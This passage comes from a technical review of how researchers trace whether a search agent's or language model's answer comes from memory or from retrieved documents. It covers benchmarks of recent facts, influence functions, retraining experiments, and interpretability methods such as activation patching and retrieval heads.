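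They also measured how often agents used the evidence after retrieving a document that supported the answer. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was below a third for all four models they report, from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

Neither figure directly measures reliance on memory. If an agent infers a new name from two pages, the name will first appear in the agent's own reasoning, even though it depends on both pages. An agent may also ignore a supporting page because it has already read the same fact elsewhere. Still, an agent that mostly followed leads from its search results would be unlikely to produce a majority of model-originated queries.

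### Questions about recent facts

The same researchers built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to test search on questions that a model can't answer from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The question writers started from databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out famous events. One question leads to an eight-minute documentary from 2026 through clues about its themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

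Reviewers then tested each question and discarded it if any of three people could solve it by web search within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones. To compare the difficulty with BrowseComp, other people attempted questions from both sets. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% across four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its main table imply a range of 14 to 36. DeepSeek v3.2 fell least, from 51.4% to 37.6%, and overtook GLM 5.1, which fell from 68.0% to 33.9%.

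People found the two sets equally hard, so the drop is good evidence that memory contributes a lot to scores on the older benchmark. It doesn't measure that contribution exactly, though. All the agents used the same search service, which may index obscure new pages less well than old ones, and people may recover from poor search results better than agents do. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later models may have learned some of the 335 answers in training.

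### Whether checking a guess counts as searching

People often search by checking guesses. A doctor who suspects a rare disease looks up that disease first, and starting from a hunch doesn't make the diagnosis worse. If an agent guesses the right person from memory and then finds pages that confirm every clue, the reader gets a well-supported answer. On this view, a high share of model-originated queries suggests efficient searching.

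In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus and recorded, for each question, which agents retrieved documents sufficient to derive the answer. On 366 questions, some agents found such documents and others didn't. The agents that found them answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. This suggests that an agent's guess was almost never right without sufficient documents to support it.

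The comparison can't show how the successful agents found their pages. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name, retrieve the right document and be counted as successful. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge of what to look for.

Two of their cases show when the strategy works. One question asked for a detail from an article whose author the agent had to identify from several clues. GLM 5.1 picked candidate authors, tested them and identified the right one after 19 rounds of searching. Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at the detail instead and failed after 90 rounds. The other question asked for the official bird of a US state, and one clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the place was abroad, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining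 clues and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another until it reached Idaho.

A guess is therefore harmless if the agent will drop it. A fact from memory that enters the answer unchecked is a more serious problem. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such facts by turning an agent's log into a graph. A language model links each query, and each fact in the answer, to the earlier search results that support it. It links anything that comes from neither the question nor a search result to a node for prior knowledge.

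They combined the amount of prior knowledge with two other features of the graph into a score and tested how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. On one benchmark, a correct run had an 84.0% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect run by the same agent. The chance fell to 77.7% when the score counted prior knowledge anywhere in the log, instead of only where it contributed to the answer. This fits the view that guesses do little harm if they go unused or later evidence replaces them.

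In one failed run, an agent linked the clues to the musician Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without any evidence, and kept collecting material about them even though some of it contradicted the question. The graph makes the first unsupported step easy to find, but it contains only what the agent wrote down. It doesn't show a fact that shaped a query without appearing in the log, or whether the model already knew a name before reading it on a page.

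### From an answer to its training documents

When an answer comes from the model's memory, the training data is its only documentary source. The same is true of a document identifier that DSI generates from its weights. To test whether an answer depends on a particular training document, an engineer could retrain the model without that document and ask the same question.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes a clean version of this experiment, in which two training runs must be identical to the last bit until one row of one batch differs, and every step after that must be deterministic. Each pair of runs tests only one of the billions of examples in a large training set.

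An influence function estimates the result without training again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible, where the loss L is high if the model gives the example's text a low probability. Now give one example, z, an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

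(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε × L(z, θ).

If ε is 0, nothing changes. If ε is −1/n, the last term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z.

At a minimum, the gradient of the loss is zero. (The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes, one for each weight.) Changing ε slightly tilts the loss, and the weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which the Hessian matrix H describes. H contains the second derivative for every pair of weights. Solving for the movement gives

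change in the weights per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The last step is to work out what this movement does to the answer. Let q be the question together with the model's answer. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on q, and setting ε to −1/n, gives

rise in L(q) if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that the model would assign its answer a lower probability without z, so z supported the answer. For a system like DSI, L(q) is the loss on the identifier's tokens, and the rest is the same.

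The Hessian can reverse the ranking of two training examples, as in this case with a two-weight model. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for the query, (2, 0) for example A and (0, 1) for example B. The dot products with the query gradient are 2 for A and 1 for B, which ranks A higher. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by these numbers, and the scores become 0.5 for A and 2 for B. The rest of the training data constrains the first weight more tightly, so removing A moves that weight only a quarter as far as removing B moves the second.

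### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian, H, has a row and a column for every weight. For a small model with 100 million weights, that is 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill about 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take far more computation than its size suggests. H may also have no usable inverse. The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum, but developers rarely train large networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions.

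Sindlinger and colleagues compare three substitutes for the full curvature matrix. K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others, this reduces the number of entries from about 348 billion to 1.2 million. EK-FAC refines K-FAC's estimate with another pass over the data. TrackStar compresses the gradients first, then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together.

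Gradient similarity is the cheapest option because it leaves H out and simply compares the two gradients. In the example with two weights, it would wrongly rank A first. But it has a justification of its own. When training takes a step of size η on example z, it moves the weights by −η∇L(z), and this changes the loss on the query by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. A method called TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the model from different stages of training:

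η₁ ∇L(q, θ₁) · ∇L(z, θ₁) + η₂ ∇L(q, θ₂) · ∇L(z, θ₂) + …

This method follows the path training took and doesn't assume that the model reached a minimum of the loss. Many studies use only the final copy of the model to save computation, which reduces the method to plain gradient similarity.

### Matching the text of an answer

Exact-text matching needs no gradients. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data of the institute's OLMo models, and links each stretch to the documents that contain it. It works within seconds because the training text is already in a sorted index.

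A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from those documents, but not that the answer would have been different without them. Testing that requires a separate experiment. If a reply contains "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", the tool may find the phrase on many pages, and the model could have given the same reply if any one of them had been missing. The tool will also miss a page that gives the same date in other words.

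### Whether influential documents state the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model's answer about a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, comes from documents that state that fact. They trained a model on English Wikipedia and checked which of 7,731 facts it had learned. They then trained another model after deleting every sentence that named both parts of a learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name occurred 30,000 times or more.

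The second model did almost as well. On 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had enough evidence, its accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 20.5% for the first model. It missed 261 facts that the first had learned. These figures imply that it still answered about 400 of the roughly 660 facts the first model knew and gained about 160 others, partly because the deletions removed tempting wrong answers. For example, without Warsaw as a competing answer, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

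The 261 lost facts give the fairest test, because the model demonstrably needed the deleted sentences. For each fact, the researchers examined the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked as most influential. Only 19% of these sentences named both parts of the fact, and 66% named just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which suggests a fault in the scoring. The fragments probably rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short fragment a lot of weight.

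The methods did better on grammar. The researchers also ranked sentences by how much more they supported a correct sentence than an incorrect counterpart. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For facts from Wikipedia, the best method reached 26%. These models were small, but results for larger ones are similar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

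Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the reason by teaching a model invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents it had learned from. One set of facts was about made-up functions that always return the same value. TRAK, another gradient-based method, found the right document 88% of the time when one document taught each function, but only 7% of the right documents when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added decoys phrased like the test question but about another function, EK-FAC's average dropped from 59% to 6%. BM25, which only compares words, found nearly all the right documents in both settings because the functions had unusual names.

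Part of the trouble lies in the loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds.

If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the token stating it a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is a hundred times smaller. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining signal. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, EK-FAC found nearly every document about the functions, even with decoys. On invented rules for sorting objects, which required the model to combine several attributes, it improved only from 19% to 55%.

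### Removing documents and training again

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so the best check is to retrain. Yu and colleagues did this with 50 facts that a small model had learned from 1.56 million examples built from encyclopedia text. Annotations identified 11,522 of these examples as stating one of the facts. The researchers removed these, or the same number chosen by another method, and retrained the model from its original starting point.

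| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts | Drop on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, usual scoring | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, new scoring | 28% | 46 points | 13.9 points |

Removing every example that states a fact did much less damage than removing the examples with high influence scores, most of which don't state it. This is strong evidence that the scores capture something causal. It also shows why text matching is a poor guide to cause, since the examples BM25 chose included most of those that state the fact, but removing them had a third of the effect of removing the best EK-FAC selection.

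The "similar facts" in the last column are others with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces. Yu and colleagues found that some top-ranked examples teach the model the pattern of answers for a relation, which would explain why removing them also damaged its answers about other people or places. Such an example is a real cause of the answer, but it doesn't help a reader who wants a source for the fact.

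It is less clear how the model kept most of the facts after losing every example annotated as stating them. It originally started from a model already trained on other text, which may have contained traces of those facts. The annotations may also have missed some examples, and the model could guess some answers from related facts.

When a fact has few sources, attribution comes closer to what people expect. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. It then removed the ten examples that attribution ranked highest for each planted fact and retrained the model. The model repeated the falsehoods less often than when simpler methods had chosen the ten examples. The planted examples were probably the model's only source for the cheese claim, because nobody else on the web makes it.

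### What stands in the way

The first obstacle with commercial systems is access. Influence functions need the model's weights and the training documents, and the companies behind the main search products publish neither. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose an experiment that starts from a saved copy of the model, edits the documents in the next stretch of training data and repeats only that stretch. This takes less computation than repeating the whole training run, but it also requires the saved copy, the state of the training algorithm and the exact order of the data, and it leaves in place whatever the model had learned before that point. The researchers had full access and still found that the usual ways of picking relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows.

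Access wouldn't solve the problem of repetition. If 3,000 training pages give the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the true leave-one-out effect of each page is close to zero, just as with duplicate passages in a prompt, and an accurate method should produce that result. An engineer could remove all 3,000, but would first have to find them, including the paraphrases. Removing every mention isn't practical for very common names. Sindlinger and colleagues kept sentences that mentioned only a frequent name such as France, because deleting them all would have removed a large part of the corpus and changed what the model learned about everything else.

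Checking attribution scores by removing individual training examples and retraining takes too much computation to do routinely for a model trained on trillions of words. *LoRIF* (2026) tested its scores this way, but only with a small model, 1,024 training sequences and 50 removals.

Retraining can also change a model's answers when no data has been removed. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model with different random numbers and removed nothing, it answered only about 86% of the 50 facts that the first version had answered. In *Learned, Then Lost*, changing a single row moved the weights 44.1% as far as changing the random numbers did, but the figure was only 3.0% by a second measure, which compares the loss on the path between the two models. An engineer who removes one document, retrains and gets a different answer therefore can't attribute the change to the document without repeating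 the experiment several times, with and without it.

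## Looking inside the model for the steps that produced the result

Retraining changes all of a model's weights at once, but anyone who has the weights can keep them fixed and change a single value while the model runs, such as the output of one attention head. If the software always picks the most probable token, nothing else varies between runs, so any difference in the output comes from that change.

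These experiments can address questions that deleting documents can't settle, such as whether reading and memory together produced the answer "Berlin" or one suppressed the other.

### Swapping values between two runs

The standard method is activation patching. An activation is any value the model computes on the way to its output, and patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for studying search models, describes the procedure as three runs. In the first two, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and saves the activations from both. In the third, the model receives one of the inputs again, but the software overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the other input.

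*How Do LLMs Cite?* used this method to study when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. In the "clean" run, the prompt contains the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asks for the capital of Uganda. In the "corrupted" run, an unrelated sentence with the same structure replaces it. The replacement has matching token lengths, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. After the answer, the model can either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's and scored each patch as

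score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the difference between the logits is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to −1. The score is (−1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2, so this head restores a fifth of the preference for citing. Copying the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run lowers the difference from 3 to 0. The score is then (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4, so corrupting this head removes 60% of the preference.

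The researchers used only pairs in which the model clearly preferred the bracket in one run and the full stop in the other. Otherwise, the denominator can be close to zero, and noise can look like a large effect. If the two differences were 0.3 and 0.1, a change of 0.1 would count as half of the behaviour.

A researcher should patch in both directions, because each direction can miss something. Suppose that citing depends on two heads, A and B:

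| How citing depends on the heads | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads are necessary | Restores nothing | Removes all citing |
| Either head is enough | Restores all citing | Removes nothing |

If either head alone is enough to produce the citation, the citation is overdetermined. A researcher who corrupts only one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, just as leave-one-out gives each of two duplicate documents a score of zero.

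### How a generative retriever gets from a query to an identifier

In *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, Reusch and Belinkov (2025) applied related methods to models built like DSI, which identify each document by a single token. Earlier researchers hadn't published their trained models, so Reusch and Belinkov trained five from T5-large, three on Natural Questions and two on TriviaQA, another set of questions.

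They began by testing whether the encoder or the decoder stores the collection. They trained four more models, each on a collection of 10,000 documents with ten left out, and attached each model's encoder to the decoder of a model that had learned all 10,000. If the encoder stored the documents, these hybrids should have failed on the missing ones, but they ranked the right document first for 31 of the 40. Even the original T5 encoder, which had no retrieval training, led to the right document for most queries, though a few documents fell below rank 1,000 and brought the average rank to about 22. The sample of missing documents is small, but both results suggest that the decoder is mainly responsible for identifying the document.

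The decoder has 24 layers, each with self-attention, cross-attention and an MLP. Reusch and Belinkov disabled one type of component at a time across a whole block of layers. They either set the components' outputs to zero, which removes everything the components contribute, or replaced them with their average over many queries, which removes only what varies from query to query. The table covers the model trained on 10,000 documents. It shows how often the right document lost first place, among queries the model had answered correctly before the change.

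| Component and replacement | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs, zero | 92.9% | 7.8% | 96.7% |
| MLPs, average | 0.8% | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| Cross-attention, average | 4.6% | 20.5% | 42.9% |
| Self-attention, average | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.1% |

The MLPs in layers 0–6 are essential, but they contribute nearly the same thing for every query. Reusch and Belinkov call these layers the priming stage because their MLPs prepare the residual stream for cross-attention in later layers. In the bridging stage, layers 7–17, cross-attention brings in information about the query from the encoder. In the interaction stage, layers 18–23, MLPs combine that information with what the model has learned about the documents. The stages are less distinct in the model trained on all of Natural Questions, where replacing the outputs of the MLPs in layers 7–17 with their averages made the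 model fail on 17.5% of the queries.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what cross-attention passes on. This technique treats an intermediate vector as the model's final one and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. For the query "who wrote the harry potter books", one head in layer 16 gave high logits to "books", "authors" and the French word "ouvrage". For a question about a football championship, another head gave high logits to "soccer" and "NFL". Document identifiers almost never appeared among the 100 highest-ranked tokens. The pattern resembles query expansion, an older search technique that adds related words to a query.

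The document identifiers come from the MLPs. When Reusch and Belinkov computed the final logits from the MLPs' outputs alone, the right document stayed first for two thirds of the queries and in the top ten for the others. When they used only the outputs of cross-attention, the right document never ranked in the top 100.

They also ran the models with only about a third of the 72 decoder components working normally. They removed self-attention from every layer and cross-attention from layers 0–6, and replaced the MLPs in layers 0–17 with their averages. On test questions, the models still put the right document first 78% to 94% as often as before. This is good evidence that the three stages describe most of what the models do when they succeed.

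The researchers traced only queries that the model had answered correctly, so their analysis doesn't cover failures. The model trained on all of Natural Questions put the right document first for about 20% of test questions. When people ask why a search returned a page, it's often because the page was the wrong one. Even for a correct result, the experiments locate the layers where the query meets information about the documents, but not the sentence in the document that determined the result.

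Self-attention plays a small role, probably because each identifier is a single token. The decoder receives only a start token, so self-attention has no earlier tokens to use. In the talk *Interpretability of Generative Information Retrieval*, Reusch extends the work to identifiers of several tokens. In those models, self-attention carries information about the query and the identifier tokens the model has already generated.

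### A version of BM25 inside a neural ranker

Many search engines pass their first candidate documents to a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one document together and outputs a relevance score. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) examined the internal workings of a small cross-encoder called MiniLM. They used path patching, which changes what one component sends directly to another and keeps everything else at its original value. Ordinary patching measures the combined effect of a change, so it doesn't show which later components received the change.

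The documents in each of their pairs differed by one word. They started with "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and added either a second "Quebec", which matches the query exactly, or "Toronto", which is only related to it. Both additions affected the score through the same heads and to nearly the same relative extent, so the model seems to treat related words much like exact matches.

The researchers traced this effect backwards from the score. In layers 0–8, 13 heads match query words to identical or similar words in the document. The total attention from a query word to the document acts as a soft count of that word's occurrences. In most of these heads, the first occurrence raises the attention sharply and later ones add little, much as BM25's k₁ limits the value of repetition. Four heads in layer 10 collect the counts, each focusing on query words of a different rarity.

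The model also needs a measure of how rare each word is. Lu and colleagues found one in the embedding matrix, which holds the vector the model assigns to each token before the first layer. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simpler patterns, and the strongest pattern gives every token one number. These numbers have a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (idf), a standard measure of word rarity.

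To check that the model uses the numbers representing how rare words are, the researchers edited the number for a single word. For the query "computer science department number", making "computer" look rarer should raise the score of a document that consists of "computer computer computer". Over many such examples, larger edits mostly produced larger score changes in the expected direction.

Lu and colleagues then wrote the mechanism as a formula. For each query word, it combines the word's rarity, its soft count and the product of the two, with coefficients fitted to the ranker's scores. Over 12 collections and a range of query lengths, the median correlation between the formula's scores and the ranker's was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A formula of the same kind with random inputs had a correlation of about 0, so the fit doesn't come just from having many coefficients.

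A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 29% of the variation in the ranker's scores unexplained, and that part matters for ranking. The formula predicts the ranker's scores better than ordinary BM25 does, but it orders documents less well. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, its median was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for both the ranker and BM25. Lu and colleagues didn't analyse the MLPs, and they acknowledge that other word-matching formulas might describe the model as well as BM25.

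The method may work less well on dense retrievers. When Parry and colleagues added query words to 1,000 texts, a few heads in a cross-encoder responded consistently, but no single head in a dense retriever responded strongly. Dense retrievers often choose the candidates that a cross-encoder then ranks, so it may be harder to explain why a page became a candidate than why it was ranked where it was.

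### What makes a model add a citation

In the experiment on Uganda's capital, patching showed that many heads and MLPs contribute to the decision to cite. The word "Uganda" appears in the document and again in the question. The question is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, but copying the activation at its "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or break citing. That activation seems to record that the document mentions the same country.

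Many heads in layers 10 to 20 add to the effect. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions have to hold at once, as when heads A and B are both necessary.

The researchers expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala". Signals from earlier layers do collect at that token late in the computation, but its representation wasn't among the strongest influences on the citation. They conclude that the model may cite by a shallow rule, such as whether the question and the document mention the same thing, and that this process may run alongside the one that writes the answer. This fits the planting test, in which a few copied words were enough to attract a citation.

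However, this evidence doesn't establish that the model follows a shallow rule. The supporting sentence both mentions Uganda and states its capital, while the unrelated sentence presumably does neither, so the model could be responding to either difference. Testing a sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would help distinguish them, because a model that cites it for "Kampala" must be going by the country's name. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they don't know how much that process overlaps with the process for citing.

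They tested their findings by scaling the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of components necessary for citing by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious ones. With only 13 cases, the true suppression rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

Across the full set of questions, amplifying the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it tells good citations from bad ones.

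A harder test used 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. An answer passed only if it cited every necessary document and no others. Amplification raised the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.024, so more than 97% of the answers still failed. Some failed only because of formatting, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. The relative gain is large, but components found on single-document questions evidently account for little of what citing several documents correctly requires.

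### Components that copy and components that recall

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that take information from the context. One kind is the retrieval head, an attention head that copies tokens from the prompt. To find these heads, they hide a sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask the model to repeat it. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence and the model then writes the same token. The head's score is the share of the sentence that it copies.

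In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve a model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its normal replies over those it wrote with its retrieval heads switched off. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, its score for writing with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. When they switched off the same number of other heads instead, the score reached only 3.45. Retrieval heads therefore seem to matter for citing, although the score remained very low. The overall gains on another model, Qwen3-8B, were modest, and at this prompt length switching off random heads worked slightly better than switching off retrieval heads.

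A fixed list of retrieval heads is a poor guide to any particular answer, because the heads that copy change from step to step. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at an average step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at some point. The sets at consecutive steps had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.28. Finding which heads copied the year "1932" therefore requires examining the steps at which the model wrote it.

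ReDeEP, a method for detecting unsupported statements, compares how much a model uses the context with how much it uses knowledge stored in its parameters. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculated ReDeEP's two scores for answers about company finances, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6b. For each attention head, the external context score measures how similar in meaning the answer sentence is to the passage the head attends to most. For each MLP layer, the parametric knowledge score measures how much the layer changes the probabilities of the next token. Unsupported sentences tended to have lower external context scores and, in later layers, higher parametric knowledge scores.

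A classifier that used both scores reached an F1 of about 75%. Its precision was only 64%, so more than a third of the answers it flagged were actually supported. It did about as well on GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Tan and colleagues present this as an advantage because it means a small model can check a larger one. But Qwen3-0.6b's activations can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini copied a sentence or recalled it. On those answers, the scores must capture how well the text fits the documents, which makes the method closer to a support check than to a causal test.

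The parametric knowledge score also measures memory only indirectly, because an MLP that changes the prediction may be processing information from the context, much as the MLPs in Reusch and Belinkov's models turned words related to the query into an identifier. The heads' context scores are also hard to interpret across models. They correlated strongly with how much the heads copy in Llama models, but Tan and colleagues found no such correlation in Qwen3-0.6b.

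Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, intervened on the choice itself. They gave models of 1 to 2 billion parameters a question together with a context that contained a false answer. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, a relevant context placed the ridge in the Americas. An irrelevant one mentioned the Americas in a sentence about gardening. The researchers averaged the activations for each kind of context and calculated

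v = average with irrelevant contexts − average with relevant contexts.

Adding a multiple of the vector v to an activation pushes the model towards recalling an answer from memory, and subtracting one pushes it towards copying from the context. Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer when the context stated a false one. With 30v added at the tokens of the false answer, it gave the true answer in up to 66% of cases on one set of questions. Subtracting 3v made it copy the false answer from a vague context in up to 34% of cases.

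The researchers conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although their push towards copying succeeded less often than their push towards recall. The push towards copying was a tenth of the size, worked at several positions in the prompt and hardly affected fluency. The push towards recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the text less fluent.

Pushing the models towards recall disrupted their attention to the false answer in the context, and they then gave the true answer from memory. They must therefore have been able to recall it all along, but reading the context overrode recall. In Halpern's terms, this is preemption, so the context alone caused the original answer. But the prompt had instructed the models to copy from the context whenever it contained an answer, and the context contradicted their memory. When both sources supply the same answer, such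 as "Berlin", they may reinforce each other instead.

### Mapping a single answer

Each of these studies describes a type of behaviour averaged over many examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to map the model's computation for one prompt. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that reconstructs the layers' outputs from features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to correspond to something people recognise, such as African countries or the start of a citation. The graph shows the features active on the prompt, with an arrow from each feature to any other feature it contributes to.

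The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activity multiplied by the dot product of that feature's output vector and the second feature's input vector. Suppose a "Uganda" feature has an activity of 3 and the dot product with a feature for African capitals is 0.4. The "Uganda" feature then contributes 1.2, which is 60% of the second feature's input if that input totals 2.0. Researchers can test the arrow by suppressing the first feature in the real model and checking whether the second weakens.

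The stand-in never reproduces the layers perfectly, so the graph needs extra nodes for the error, and nobody can interpret what passes through them. Many prompts also produce graphs too tangled to read. A limitation especially important for search is that the basic method holds the attention weights fixed. A graph can then show that a head carried "1932" from a passage to the answer, but not why the head attended to that passage rather than the other four.

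Newer tools read out what a model represents partway through its computation instead of mapping the whole computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They report that it finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, but describe the work as preliminary.

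If someone asks which river flows through Shakespeare's birthplace, such a lens might show "Stratford" in a middle layer even though the model never writes it. This would suggest that the model had worked out the birthplace. To show that the answer depended on it, a researcher would have to replace "Stratford" with another town in that layer and see whether the answer changed.

### Features that share neurons

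A network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading features across several neurons, which is called superposition. This makes a full explanation much harder than it would be if each neuron represented one feature. With two neurons, for example, a network can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the neurons' activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so the network recovers the feature exactly.

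If the features (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are active together, each has a reading of only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Switching off the first neuron also disturbs all three features, so we can't learn from that experiment what any one of them does.

Researchers who hope to reverse-engineer models reply that this is a reason to study directions instead of neurons. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Farahani and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who used this technique to find features associated with the choice between context and memory, and could bias a model towards either source by changing them. This is a good reply for the features the method finds, but the dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained,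 and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so nobody has a final list of a model's parts.

### Backup components

Removing a component can cause others to compensate. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit for "1932", and another head adds 4 whenever the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1, so that head looks unimportant.

Reusch and Belinkov first patched each component in one layer at a time and saw no drop in performance. They suspect that redundancy let the model recover, and they found their three stages only after disabling whole blocks of layers. When Lin and colleagues masked the heads that were copying, other heads started to copy. The newly active heads included, on average, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 that usually score highest. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. Lin and colleagues conclude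 that the original heads are irreplaceable, at least on this test.

Researchers can address this problem by disabling components in groups, but they have to guess which ones belong together. They can also use path patching, which freezes the other components so that no backup can compensate. In the example with two heads, path patching would give the first head an effect of 5 instead of 1.

Both figures are correct, just as both figures were when an engineer deleted a page from the prompt or from the index. The smaller figure measures how much the model's output depends on having the head, and the larger measures what the head contributed in the original run. The larger figure is usually better for explaining an answer the model has already given. But a frozen model is in a state that no real prompt would produce, so a researcher has to assume that the measured effect is still meaningful.

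### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even without backups, two different accounts of a network can fit everything it does. Let x be a signal from memory and y a signal from a document, and suppose that a tiny network computes

h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x − y, output = h₁ + h₂ = 2x.

In a neuron-by-neuron description, the document affects both neurons, and the effects cancel. The network can also be described as storing memory along one direction and the document along another, with the output depending only on the memory direction. Both descriptions predict every output correctly, but they suggest different answers to whether the model used the document. Ablating h₁ adds to the ambiguity because the output becomes x − y, which makes the document, y, appear to matter.

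The ranker study has a practical version of this difficulty. Lu and colleagues compared the model with BM25 because BM25 is well known and earlier work had found signs of it in neural rankers. If another formula also combines word counts with word rarity, much of the same evidence would support that formula too.

Defenders of this research can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, since different explanations of the same result can both be accurate. If two explanations predict different results for an intervention, a researcher can carry it out and discard the one whose prediction fails. This reply is persuasive for anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior or repair it. It is less helpful for finding out whether a particular document contributed to an answer, because the conclusion can depend on which of two equally accurate explanations the researcher picks.

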